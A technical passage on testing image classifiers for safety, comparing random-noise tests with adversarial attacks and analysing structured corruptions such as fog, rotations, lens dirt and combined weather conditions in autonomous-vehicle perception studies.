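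Lowering the error rate moves the nearest error surprisingly little:

| Error rate in noise | Distance to nearest error | Typical noise length divided by that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 43 |
| 1% | 0.23 | 24 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.37 | 15 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 | 12 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.60 | 9 |

Cutting the error rate in noise from 1% to one in a million only about doubles the distance to the nearest error. Increasing that distance to 5.54, the length of the noise itself, would require an error rate of about 10⁻⁶⁶⁹.

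Noise can be a good detector of nearby errors if the boundary is flat and the noise is strong enough. For a flat boundary 0.23 away, the formula implies that about one noisy copy in a hundred crosses it, so a few hundred draws would almost certainly reveal the weakness. If 30,000 draws produced no errors, the failure probability would be at most one in 10,000 at 95% confidence, which would mean that a flat boundary is at least 0.37 away.

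### The square-root gap

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) distinguished robustness to random noise from robustness to adversarial perturbations and related the two for linear classifiers, whose boundaries are flat. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended the relation to curved boundaries. It examines how far an image has to move in a random direction before its label changes.

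When the decision boundary is flat, an image at distance r from it typically has to move about r√d in a random direction to reach it, where d is the number of values in the image. This is because the squares of a random unit vector's d components add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d, and the component pointing at the boundary has a typical size of 1/√d. For 3,072 values, √d is about 55, and for the ImageNet classifiers in their experiments it is close to 400. A classifier can therefore appear very robust to random noise even when its boundary is very close to the image.

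They also study semi-random noise, in which an attacker looks for the smallest harmful perturbation that combines m independent, randomly chosen directions. The required length is about r√(d/m), so if m is 1% of d, the attacker needs a perturbation only ten times as long as the smallest one possible. Noise that is almost entirely random can therefore be dangerous if a person or process can adjust the small part that isn't.

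Fawzi and colleagues tested this rule on two small networks and on two ImageNet networks, VGG-F and VGG-19. For m between d/100 and d/4, the ratio of measured to predicted length averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 in every case. They also searched among combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", at various sizes and positions, and found a faint pattern that made a network label an image "pineapple", although the words had not been chosen for their effect on the network. The theory assumes random directions, so perturbations whose parts vary together need separate treatment.

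The proof for curved boundaries requires them to be very nearly flat. With m at 1% of d, the boundary may bend no more sharply than a ball whose radius is 500 times the boundary's distance from the image. For a single random direction and 3,072 values, the radius must be at least 15,000 times that distance. Fawzi and colleagues couldn't measure the curvature in all dimensions, so they plotted two-dimensional slices, which looked almost flat except where the regions of three classes meet. Slices can't rule out a sharp bend in some other direction, so the close agreement in their experiments is better evidence than the plots.

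In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) extend the analysis to other kinds of noise, including sparse noise and Gaussian noise correlated between pixels. They report that their bounds accurately predict how deep networks behave.

### What follows without a flat boundary

One result holds for any model. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality concerns the distance from a noisy copy of an image to the nearest error. If a model errs on a share μ of the noisy copies, with μ below one half, then

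median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error ≤ −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

The two sides are equal when the boundary is flat. With a flat boundary and a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, half of the noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error, and no other boundary shape with the same error rate gives a larger median distance. A developer who wants noisy images to be safe from small attacks therefore has to reduce the error rate in noise.

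This inequality concerns the distance to an error from a typical noisy copy, not from the clean image. A model could be right at every point within 5.71 of x and wrong everywhere beyond. About 1% of noisy copies lie beyond 5.71, so the noise test would give the same 1% as before. The typical noisy copy is 5.54 from x and therefore about 0.17 from an error, as the inequality requires, but the clean image is 5.71 from the nearest error.

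Suppose a model is right at distances up to 0.1 from x, wrong between 0.1 and 5, and right beyond 5. Gaussian noise at σ = 0.1 has a length below 5 less than once in 100 trillion draws, so the model passes practically any noise test at that setting. Yet it gives the wrong answer on almost every image that a person would call similar to x. A tester who repeated the test at σ = 0.05 would discover this immediately, since the noise would then have a length of about 2.8. That is a good reason to test at several strengths, but doing so wouldn't reveal a thin spike of wrong answers that almost all noise misses at every strength.

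Real networks don't look like either of these models, but the models show that an error rate in noise doesn't determine the distance to the nearest error unless something is known about the boundary. The nearest error can be close to the clean image even when the error rate is low, although a high rate does prove that errors lie close to typical noisy copies.

### How flat the boundaries of real networks are

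Ford and colleagues tested the flat-boundary formula on networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise strength at which the network erred on 1% of noisy copies. They then calculated how far away the nearest error would be if the boundary were flat, and compared that with the distance to the nearest error a gradient attack could find. The two distances were close for most images, both in networks with ordinary training and in networks trained on noise. The adversarially trained network deviated most from the formula, with its nearest errors further away than predicted.

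The agreement depends on the attack, which can overestimate the distance to the nearest error but never underestimate it. Individual images can also deviate a lot. In one example, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. The formula predicts a distance of about 0.25 to the nearest poodle error, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.19. But an attack that allowed any wrong label found an image at distance 0.024, which the network labelled an indri, a kind of lemur. An estimate based on the poodle errors alone would have placed the nearest error about ten times too far away. The noise in this test had a length of about 31, more than a thousand times the distance to the indri.

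For a given error rate in noise, the isoperimetric inequality limits how far a typical noisy image can be from the nearest error. The five networks tested came close to this limit. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training increased the distance mainly by lowering the error rate in noise.

One exception was a network for handwritten digits, where adversarial training improved robustness to small attacks but not accuracy under noise. Testing with noise alone would have missed that improvement. Ford and colleagues attribute the difference to a decision boundary that isn't close to flat.

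A noise score can also change greatly for reasons that have little to do with the model. The public version of ImageNet-C stores its noisy images as JPEG files. At the highest level of Gaussian noise, an ImageNet network trained on noise was 57% accurate on uncompressed images and 10% accurate on the JPEG files, although people can hardly see the difference. The isoperimetric inequality makes this less surprising, because a noisy copy the network gets right is often close to one it gets wrong. For a safety case, the tester should apply noise in the same form, and at the same point in the processing, as the camera would produce it.

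### When random draws miss an error

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, draw a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same flat boundary. Let ε be the distance from an image to the boundary, and draw perturbations evenly from a ball of radius δ around the image, where δ is at least ε. In n dimensions, the probability that a draw crosses the boundary satisfies

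P ≤ ½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

The bound comes from comparing volumes. The harmful perturbations fill the cap of the ball that lies beyond the boundary. That cap fits inside half of a smaller ball, centred on the nearest point of the boundary, with radius √(δ² − ε²). The volume of a ball grows with the nth power of its radius, so the smaller ball has (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2) times the volume of the larger one, and the bound is half of that. In thousands of dimensions, the smaller ball has far less volume even if its radius is only slightly shorter.

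For n = 3,072 the bound gives:

| Radius of the noise | Largest possible share of harmful draws |
|---|---|
| 5 times the distance to the boundary | 3 in 10²⁸ |
| 10 times | 1 in 10 million |
| 20 times | 1 in 100 |
| 50 times | 27 in 100 |

A tester who uses noise five times as long as the smallest harmful perturbation will never find an error, and one who uses noise ten times as long will need at least 10 million draws on average. Sutton and colleagues conclude that random perturbations are an inefficient way to detect adversarial weakness, because the number of draws needed grows exponentially with the dimension.

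This is consistent with the 1% error rate in Ford and colleagues' example because the noise lengths differ. The noise in that example is 24 times as long as the distance to the boundary, while Sutton and colleagues' calculations mostly concern noise that is only a few times as long. The exponential growth occurs when the length of the noise stays fixed while the number of pixels increases. Noise of a fixed strength per pixel gets longer in proportion to √n, and its chance of crossing a flat boundary at a given distance doesn't change. Sutton and colleagues warn that limiting the change per pixel gives different results from limiting the total length.

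The share of random draws that cross the boundary therefore depends on how its distance compares with σ, the noise strength per pixel. If the distance is 2σ, more than 2% of draws cross, and if it is 6σ, one in a billion does. Stronger noise crosses distant boundaries more often, but it also damages the image, and errors on badly damaged images may be unrelated to weaknesses near the clean one.

Another of their theorems covers the case with no gap between the data and the boundary. Two classes of points are spread evenly over two half-balls, with the boundary between their flat faces. If the faces touch, the probability that a random perturbation changes a label stays above a fixed level, however large the number of dimensions n. This is because most points in a high-dimensional half-ball lie close to its flat face, at a typical distance that shrinks like 1/√n, and the component of the noise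 directed toward the face shrinks at the same rate. If a fixed gap separates the faces, the noise becomes too weak to cross it as n grows, although an attacker can still cross it with a small perturbation. A small gap between the data and the boundary is therefore enough to hide the weakness from random testing.

### The experiments behind the theorem

Sutton and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into pairs of classes, such as cats and aeroplanes, and trained a separate network to distinguish the two classes in each pair. They then ran a simple attack on every image that a network classified correctly. For each image whose label the attack could change, they drew 2,000 random perturbations from a ball whose radius was a multiple of the attack's length and recorded whether any of them changed the label.

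The attack worked on about 90% of the CIFAR-10 test images. Random perturbations twice as long as the attack changed the label on only 0.17% of those images, and perturbations five times as long on 2.57%. At ten times the length, the figure rose to 40.57%. These are medians over nine class pairs. They repeated the experiment with six classes from the German traffic-sign benchmark, again in pairs, and with two standard ImageNet networks that choose among 1,000 classes:

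| Test images | Values per image | Attack succeeded | Noise 5 times as long succeeded | Noise 10 times as long succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90.0% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Traffic signs | 2,700 | 77.0% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 150,528 | 94.2% | Not measured | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 150,528 | 97.1% | Not measured | 1.4% |

The noise percentages are shares of the images on which the attack succeeded, and an image counted if even one of 2,000 noise draws succeeded. Even under that generous rule, noise ten times as long as the attack failed to reveal the weakness on about 98% of the vulnerable ImageNet images. The difference from CIFAR-10 is probably mostly due to ImageNet's much larger number of values per image, though the networks and tasks differ too.

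On CIFAR-10, however, the noise was harmful far more often than the theorem seems to allow. At ten times the distance to the boundary, the chance of at least one harmful draw in 2,000 should be at most 0.02%, but 40.57% of the images had one. At five times the distance, even one harmful draw should practically never occur.

The most likely explanation is that the attack overestimated the distance to the boundary. It computed the gradient once, at the original image, and then tried longer and longer steps in that direction. Sutton and colleagues point out that the length of the step found this way is only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest error. With 3,072 values, noise about 17 times as long as the true distance crosses a flat boundary once in 2,000 draws. If the nearest error were at 60% of the attack's length, noise ten times as long as the attack would therefore change the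 label about once in 2,000 draws. For noise five times as long as the attack to change the label at the same rate, the nearest error would have to be at 30% of the attack's length.

Two of their examples fit this explanation. In one, an attack of length 0.39 changed the label of an aeroplane, as did four of 2,000 random perturbations ten times as long. Noise of that length has a standard deviation of about 0.07 per value. If the boundary were flat, an error rate of 0.2% at this strength would place it 0.20 from the image, about half the attack's length. In the other, an attack of length 1.94 changed the label of a cat, as did 83 of 2,000 random perturbations, again ten times as long. The same calculation places the boundary about 0.61 from the image, less than a third of the attack's length. Noise succeeded on both of these images, so the attack may have been more accurate on the others.

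Curved boundaries could also raise the success rate, since random perturbations are more likely to cross a boundary that bends around the image than a flat one. Some of the noise was also extreme. For the cat, it had a standard deviation of about 0.35 per value on a scale from 0 to 1, which may have obscured too much of the cat for the network to recognise it.

The theorem therefore predicts success rates poorly when the tester knows only an attack's length, but a much weaker claim is enough for the safety argument. On almost all the vulnerable images, 2,000 random draws at twice the attack's length found nothing. At five times the length, they still found nothing on about 95% or more of those images.

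### What each kind of training improves

Sutton and colleagues found little benefit from training on noise, which might be expected to move the boundary away from the images because a flat boundary that noise rarely crosses must be further away. When they added random changes of up to 0.5 to every value during training, the accuracy of the network that separates cars from birds fell from 96.7% to 92.1% on clean test images, and the attack's success rate on correctly classified images rose from 86.1% to 98.3%. For the network that separates aeroplanes from cars, the attack's success rate fell from 86.9% to 74.4%, but accuracy also fell, from 96.5% to 89.5%.

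Zhang and colleagues compared training methods on a much larger scale in PRBench, which covers 229 models, seven datasets and ten network designs, including two families of vision transformers. They found that adversarial training usually improved both adversarial and probabilistic robustness, while training on random perturbations substantially improved only probabilistic robustness. The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10. The attack is the Carlini-Wagner attack, a strong gradient search. The last two columns give the average probability that a correctly classified image keeps its label when every pixel value changes by a random amount up to the limit.

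| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Random changes up to 0.03 | Random changes up to 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | 97.6% | 47.1% |
| Random noise | 94.2% | 0.02% | 99.1% | 70.5% |
| Worst share of random draws | 89.9% | 0.0% | 98.7% | 68.3% |
| Adversarial | 83.8% | 49.2% | 99.6% | 94.9% |
| Hybrid | 86.4% | 47.4% | 99.7% | 95.5% |

The third method, from Robey and colleagues, is based on conditional value-at-risk. It reached 33.5% under a standard projected gradient attack but 0.0% under the stronger attack in the table, so it appeared to gain adversarial robustness only because the first attack was weak. The hybrid method is a form of adversarial training that looks for the harmful perturbation with the largest region of errors around it. It gave the best probabilistic robustness in the table but took 160 seconds per pass through the training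 data, compared with 30 for adversarial training and 3 for training on noise.

The comparison between the second and fourth rows matters most for an assessor. Under small random changes, the noise-trained network scored 99.1% and the adversarially trained one 99.6%. This half-point difference is the only sign in the small-noise results that the noise-trained network has almost no resistance to attack, while the adversarially trained one withstands it on about half of the test images. Larger noise separates them much better, with scores of 70.5% and 94.9%. This fits the flat-boundary formula, since stronger noise reaches boundaries that are further away.

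The adversarially trained network also did better under noise that its training never included. With Gaussian noise at the 0.12 setting, it kept the right label with probability 91.5%, compared with 70.5% for a network trained on Gaussian noise. Zhang and colleagues cautiously suggest from results like these that developers may have little practical need for separate methods to improve probabilistic robustness, because adversarial training improves it as a side effect.

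That depends on how one counts the images a network gets wrong without noise, which the benchmark leaves out of its probabilistic score. If these images stay wrong under noise, the share of all test images labelled correctly is roughly the clean accuracy times the score. For random changes up to 0.03, this gives 93% for the noise-trained network and 84% for the adversarially trained one, which therefore makes more than twice as many errors. For changes up to 0.12, the noise-trained network does worse, with about 66% correct compared with 80%. A carmaker that expects only mild noise would still choose the noise-trained network, as in Wang, Webb and Rainforth's comparison, unless it also worried about attacks.

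Excluding images that the network misclassifies without added noise makes sense, because a network that labels a stop sign "yield" however much noise the tester adds isn't robust in any useful sense. Zhang and colleagues say that Robey and colleagues' code appears to include such images in its robustness score, and Zhang's group corrected this in their own comparison. But a safety case covers all the images a camera produces, so it also needs to include the errors on images without added noise.

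Better robustness to noise also doesn't imply better robustness to other corruptions. Ford and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 images with the most severe loss of contrast, an ordinary network was 85.7% accurate and an adversarially trained one only 55.3%. Training on noise also lowered accuracy on images with severe fog and contrast changes.

Even a good score under attack may not cover the worst case. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robustness to attacks, using several definitions of perturbation size. The usual score is based on the largest change to any input value, while another definition adds up the changes to all the values. Robustness was 12.3 points below the usual score when averaged over the definitions and 23.5 points below it under the least favourable one. This means that adversarially trained models can still make errors after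 small changes in directions that their training neglected, but the gap does not measure what noise tests miss, because these were attacks rather than random noise.

### Measures between the average and the worst case

An average over random draws gives almost no weight to a rare error, and the worst case gives it all the weight. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, propose a sliding scale between these extremes. Let ℓ be the model's loss under a random perturbation δ. They measure

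(𝔼[ℓ(δ)^q])^(1/q),

where q is a number from 1 upwards. At q = 1 this is the ordinary average. As q grows, the largest losses dominate, and in the limit the measure approaches the maximum.

Suppose that 99 of 100 perturbations give a loss of 0.1 and one gives a loss of 5. The measure is 0.15 at q = 1, 0.51 at q = 2, 3.2 at q = 10 and 4.8 at q = 100. A developer can therefore report a curve instead of a single average, and a steep rise would show that the average hides a few severe failures.

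Estimating the curve is much harder than defining it. Suppose the loss of 5 occurs only once in a billion perturbations. At q = 10 the true value is then about 0.63, well above the usual loss of 0.1, so in principle the measure detects the rare error. But a tester who draws a million perturbations will almost certainly see only losses of 0.1 and report 0.1 for every q, because raising q only gives more weight to large losses that appear in the sample.

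Robey and colleagues raise a similar objection to training with this measure. They say that nobody can compute it efficiently and that the choice of q has no clear connection to the robustness of the resulting model. For a safety engineer, q = 10 lacks the obvious meaning of a tolerance of one failure in 1,000 perturbations. The semi-random noise that Fawzi and colleagues study offers another intermediate test with a more concrete meaning, since m is the number of directions the attacker controls. But this test requires a search as well as random draws.

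### Using a noise test as evidence about the worst case

Noise tests are most useful when a developer claims that a model resists attacks. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences for ImageNet networks, including JPEG compression of the input, random resizing and methods that remove noise from the image. These had seemed to work because they denied gradient attacks a usable gradient, but none improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. With little effort, the inventors could have run this check and learned that the decision boundary had probably not moved. The network for handwritten digits shows that a real improvement can also fail the check, so a poor result is a reason to investigate further but doesn't prove that a defence is ineffective.

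An assessor who uses a noise test to estimate a distance needs the error rate for each image. Benchmarks usually report the average, which can hide large differences between images. If a few images account for all the errors, the assessor cannot estimate a distance for the rest.

An assessor can also test the assumption of a flat boundary, by repeating Ford and colleagues' comparison on a sample of the images from the ODD:

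1. For each image, find the noise strength at which the model errs on about 1% of noisy copies.
2. Multiply that strength by 2.33 to get the distance that a flat boundary would imply.
3. Run a strong attack, free to choose any wrong label, and record the distance to the nearest error it finds.
4. Compare the two distances.

The first two steps take little computation. With 1,000 draws per image at the right strength, the predicted distance has a standard error of about 5%, because it changes slowly with the error rate. If the attack finds errors much closer than predicted, as it did for the panda, the boundary isn't flat enough for the noise score to indicate the worst case. If it finds errors only at much greater distances, either the model resembles Ford and colleagues' adversarially trained network or the attack is too weak, and the assessor should try a stronger one.

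Close agreement would justify using noise to compare later versions of the same model, for example to detect whether retraining has moved the boundary closer. If attackers are a realistic threat, the assessor still has to run the attack on each new version before approving it, because retraining can also change the boundary's shape. Agreement also wouldn't prove anything about images outside the sample, and the assessor needs a certificate to claim that no errors exist.

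## What random test suites miss when perturbations are structured

Haze can shift every pixel value in the same direction without anyone designing it to fool a network, whereas independent random noise almost never does. If a colour image has 3,072 values between 0 and 1, and independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added to each, the increases and decreases largely cancel. The average brightness typically changes by only 0.1/√3,072, or about 0.002. A uniform haze that adds 0.1 to every value has about the same Euclidean length as the noise, 5.54, but changes the average brightness by 0.1, which is 55 times as much. The noise would brighten the image by at least that much about once in 10⁶⁶⁹ draws.

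A perturbation is structured if its parts vary together across pixels, video frames, sensors or scene depth, whether or not anyone designed it to cause errors. Haze is one example.

The brightness example is a special case of a general rule. Independent Gaussian noise has the same average squared component in every direction, so in a space with n dimensions, any k perpendicular directions contain on average k/n of its squared length. A structured perturbation of the same length can lie entirely in those k directions, which makes it √(n/k) times as strong there as the noise. For uniform haze, k is 1. With k = 10 and n = 3,072, the structured perturbation is still about 18 times as strong.

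Stronger noise doesn't solve the problem, because changing the average brightness by 0.1 in a typical draw would require noise with a standard deviation of about 5.5 per value, which is 5.5 times the full range from black to white.

The k/n rule gives only the small share of the noise that falls along a given set of directions. Experiments are needed to find out whether changes in those directions do any harm, because that depends on the network. For example, a network might ignore brightness altogether.

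### Broad patterns and fine detail

Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency patterns change gradually across the image, while high-frequency patterns alternate from pixel to pixel. Noise drawn independently for each pixel spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) measured the energy of common corruptions at each frequency and found that fog and loss of contrast, like natural images, have most of their energy at low frequencies.

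They then added noise of a fixed length to CIFAR-10 images, confined to a chosen band of frequencies. One colour channel of such an image has 1,024 frequencies, and independent noise puts only about 0.9% of its energy into the lowest nine. When all the noise was in those nine, a network with ordinary training made less than half as many errors as networks trained on noise or on attacks. Under high-frequency noise, the ordinary network did far worse than the other two. A standard noise test could therefore lead someone worried about gradual changes across the image to choose the wrong network.

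The same trade-off appears with more realistic corruptions. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over five severities for each corruption. AutoAugment trains a network on a varied mixture of image transformations that its developers tuned for accuracy on clean images. Yin and colleagues removed brightness and contrast changes from the mixture because the test includes them.

| Images | Ordinary training | Noise | Adversarial | AutoAugment |
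|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| Impulse noise | 54.3% | 83.1% | 68.8% | 85.6% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
| Low contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% | 86.1% |

Training on noise raised average accuracy by 5.6 points, but accuracy fell by 18 points in fog and by 25 under low contrast. On mean Corruption Error, where lower is better and the ordinary network is set to 100, the noise-trained network scored 98. The same results therefore look like a clear gain on one measure and almost none on the other, and a carmaker could not learn from either that accuracy fell in fog. On ImageNet, too, noise training raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 44.9% to 69.6% and lowered it in fog from 57.2% to 47.4%.

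Yin and colleagues attribute this to the parts of an image that a network relies on. They trained and tested ImageNet networks on heavily filtered images. Accuracy stayed above 30% when only low frequencies remained and the images looked like simple blobs of colour. It was about 50% when only high frequencies remained, although people could hardly see anything in those images. Networks can therefore use both kinds of information. Noise mostly ruins fine detail, so a network trained on noisy images learns to rely on broad patterns, which fog damages.

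Giving random noise more energy at low frequencies, to match fog, doesn't make it a substitute for fog. Yin and colleagues trained a network with artificial "fog noise" that had the same typical strength as fog at every frequency but combined the wave patterns at random. The network became more robust to individual low-frequency patterns, but its accuracy in the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. Evidently, perturbations with the same energy at each frequency can have very different effects on what a network learns.

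Researchers have suggested that networks can learn to ignore fine detail much more easily than broad patterns, because natural images consist mostly of broad patterns. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) likewise describes robustness to fog, haze and contrast changes as harder to achieve than robustness to noise.

### The same pattern in every image

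An ordinary noise test draws new random noise for each image, but a defective sensor might add the same faint stripes to every picture. Yin and colleagues tested something similar by adding a single wave pattern to ImageNet photographs, with only its sign chosen at random. Certain patterns with an L2 norm of 24 cut accuracy from 76.2% to below 10%, although people could still recognise the objects. In a colour channel of 224 × 224 pixels, that norm corresponds to a typical change of about 0.11 per value. Patterns with a norm of 15.7 cut accuracy to below 30%.

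They found these patterns by measuring the error rate for one frequency at a time. Their ImageNet map covers a 63 × 63 block of frequencies, which contains about 2,000 distinct patterns. Random noise contains a little of each pattern and would almost never consist of just one. Researchers call a pattern that fools a network on most images a universal perturbation.

Such a pattern can also concentrate failures in a few vehicles. Suppose one camera in 10,000 develops a fault that makes its network wrong on 90% of images, and that the other cameras never fail. The average failure probability over all cameras is then 0.9 in 10,000, which would satisfy a limit of one in 10,000, but a car with the faulty camera could hardly recognise anything. A safety case for a fleet would need a separate limit for individual vehicles, or a way to detect the fault.

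### Rotations and shifts

A rotated photograph can differ from the original at almost every pixel, but one number, the angle, determines all the changes. Horizontal and vertical shifts add two more numbers. For very small movements, the resulting perturbations lie close to a three-dimensional subspace. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so independent noise puts only about 3/3,072, or 0.1%, of its energy in that subspace.

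In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated test images by up to 30° and shifted them by up to about 10% of their size in each direction. A single random transformation per image lowered the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network from 92.6% to 60.9%. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 76.0% to 63.4%.

Adversarial training against small pixel changes did not help. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was 58.3% accurate under the same random transformations, slightly below the ordinary network. When a search chose the most harmful rotation and shift it could find for each image of a handwritten digit, the ordinary network was 26.0% accurate and the adversarially trained one only 1.2%. A certificate of robustness to small pixel changes may therefore be no evidence of how a system performs after its camera has moved.

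Rotating an image also cuts off its corners, which might explain some of the errors. Engstrom and colleagues checked this by placing the images on a larger black canvas so that nothing was lost. The search still reduced accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet. The size of the rotations is a more serious limitation for road vehicles. A car's camera is unlikely to turn by 30°, so these figures don't show how accurate a network would be after a realistic knock of 1° or 2°.

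### Fog and distance

Fog hides distant objects more than near ones, but an ordinary photograph doesn't record distance. A tester who adds fog to the photograph has to estimate the distances or ignore them.

Leaving them out can make the test much too easy. In the fog formula from the braking example, with a visibility of 100 metres, an object 10 metres away keeps 74% of its contrast and a pedestrian 50 metres away keeps 22%. Suppose a tester instead applies a uniform haze that leaves 48% everywhere, the average of the two. The pedestrian then has more than twice the contrast that real fog would leave, and is as visible as someone 24 metres away in that fog. A detector could pass this test and still miss the pedestrian at the distance where the car has to start braking.

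A simulator avoids the problem because it stores every object's position. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) used the CARLA simulator to drive a car towards a stop sign in different weather. As they increased the fog density from zero to 67%, the YOLOv8 detector's confidence in the sign fell, whether or not something partly hid it. Adverse conditions also impaired detection more when the sign was further away. The researchers acknowledge that CARLA simplifies weather considerably and doesn't produce photorealistic images, so the results are stronger evidence about the effect of distance than about detector performance in real fog.

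### Dirt that stays on the lens

A video of T frames with n values each has nT values. A smudge that looks the same in every frame lies in an n-dimensional subspace, because its values in the first frame determine the rest. By the k/n rule, noise drawn independently for each frame puts n/(nT) = 1/T of its energy in that subspace, or about 3% for one second of video at 30 frames per second.

Correlation between errors matters whenever a system combines several frames. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 20% of frames, and the car brakes if it finds the pedestrian in any of ten frames. If each miss is independent, the car fails to brake about once in 10 million approaches. If the misses come from a smudge that hides the pedestrian throughout 20% of approaches, the car fails to brake in one approach out of five. The error rate per frame is 20% in both cases, so a test on single frames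 couldn't distinguish them.

Realistic tests of this kind are difficult to set up. The preprint *Development of an Effective Corruption-Related Scenario-Based Testing Approach for Robustness Verification* (Hsiang and Chen, 2023) reviews several ways to imitate raindrops on a windscreen. Some researchers held a wet pane of glass a few centimetres in front of the camera. This reproduces the refraction exactly but works only for static scenes, because the researchers also need a matching picture without the water. Others computed the drops from a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene, which took three minutes per image. Another group photographed a computer screen through wet glass, which is quick but can distort colours and makes the amount of water hard to measure.

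Vassilev and colleagues observed a lasting failure on a real road when they drove a test vehicle towards a stop sign at 10 mph while a person stood partly in front of the sign. The average confidence of five detectors was high from about 28 to 12 metres, then fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at around 10 metres and recovered at about 7 metres. The driver had slowed to around 5 mph, so the car would take about 1.3 seconds to cover the three metres between the drop and the recovery, and a camera recording 30 frames per second would capture about 40 frames. A braking system that relied on the detectors might have released the brakes before they detected the sign again.

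### When conditions combine

That drive was one of two checks on a much larger simulation study. In the simulator, the car approached the sign at 30 mph. Vassilev and colleagues averaged the five detectors' confidence, counting any value below 0.20 as zero. The car needed 25.55 metres to stop on a dry road, so a scene passed if the average reached 0.75 before the car was that close to the sign and stayed at or above 0.75 from then on.

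In one set of tests, Vassilev and colleagues varied cloud, rain, fog and the height and direction of the sun, with three levels of each. They combined all 3⁵ = 243 conditions with four levels of obstruction, from a fully visible sign to a heavily obscured one, which gave 972 scenes. A further 1,056 scenes used more extreme weather and additional obstructions, including trees and altered signs. Many of the scenes in the first set passed. Fog and a low sun had the largest effects among the weather and lighting conditions. The table gives some of the scenes they describe in detail.

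| Scene | Average confidence at 25.55 m | What happened closer to the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day, parked ambulance partly hiding the sign | About 0 | Passed 0.75 at 13.55 m |
| Same ambulance, rain at night | About 0 | Rose to 0.68, fell to 0.55, reached 0.75 at about 12.5 m |
| Same ambulance, cloud, rain and fog at night | About 0 | Passed 0.75 at 11–12 m |
| Altered sign, clear day | 0.40 | Rose to 0.70, fell to 0.42, recovered at about 8 m |
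| Altered sign, glare from straight ahead | 0.40 | Rose to 0.82, fell to 0.40, recovered at about 8 m |
| Altered sign, dense fog and low sun | 0.02 | Passed 0.75 at 11–12 m |

The altered sign had a different colour, contrast and texture. It failed the test even on a clear day, and glare did not change the confidence at 25.55 metres. The glare scene may not be a good test of glare, because its sun is 10° below the horizon, which the study elsewhere treats as night. Dense fog and a low sun reduced the confidence from 0.40 to 0.02.

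That drop doesn't establish that an altered sign and fog are especially dangerous together, because Vassilev and colleagues don't give the confidence for an unaltered sign in the same fog and light. If it was also close to zero, the alteration added nothing. If it was 0.80, each problem alone left the car with some evidence of the sign, and the two together removed it. Similarly, the ambulance alone was enough to make the scene fail, and worse weather delayed detection by only another metre or two. The study shows clearly that these scenes are hard, but estimating the interaction would require all four cases: neither problem, each alone, and both.

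The average confidence is also an imperfect measure of danger, since a car might brake at a confidence below 0.75. On the other hand, the rainy scenes use the stopping distance for a dry road. With a one-second reaction time, Vassilev and colleagues' formula gives 25.84 metres on dry asphalt and 50.72 metres on wet asphalt. Rain therefore makes the sign harder to detect and requires the car to detect it from about twice as far away, which a test on single images can't reveal.

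The results don't give a failure probability. Vassilev and colleagues chose the scenes in the table because they were interesting, and they don't report what proportion of all scenes failed or how often each scene occurs on real roads.

Covering pairs of conditions is much easier than covering every combination. Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg (2018), in *nn-dependability-kit*, illustrate this with six photographs of a German motorway, which they sort by weather, time of day, lane, bend and road surface. The photographs cover 8% of the 72 possible combinations of these attributes but 56% of the 57 pairs.

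*TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) investigates how well tests of single perturbations and pairs predict the effect of three or four at once. Because perturbations often interact, Arif and colleagues train a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, instead of multiplying the accuracies under each perturbation. Multiplying would work if perturbations acted independently. A network that is 90%, 80% and 70% accurate under three separate perturbations would then be about 50% accurate under all three.

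They used five tasks, including traffic-sign recognition under darkening, video transmission errors and blur. Each perturbation had six levels, including zero for absent, so three perturbations have 216 combinations, of which 91 involve at most two perturbations. They trained the forest on those 91 and used it to predict the network's accuracy on the other 125, which saved 58% of the computation. On the four image tasks, stopping each test once its result had settled increased the saving to between 62% and 83%.

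More than 90% of the predictions were within 10 points of the true accuracy, although this figure includes the 91 combinations the forest was trained on. In the most severe region, where all three perturbations were at level 3 or higher, the error in the average accuracy was at most 10.9 points. That is larger than the aggregate error of under 7% in the paper's summary. Errors were generally larger and more variable for traffic signs and handwritten digits than for the other tasks.

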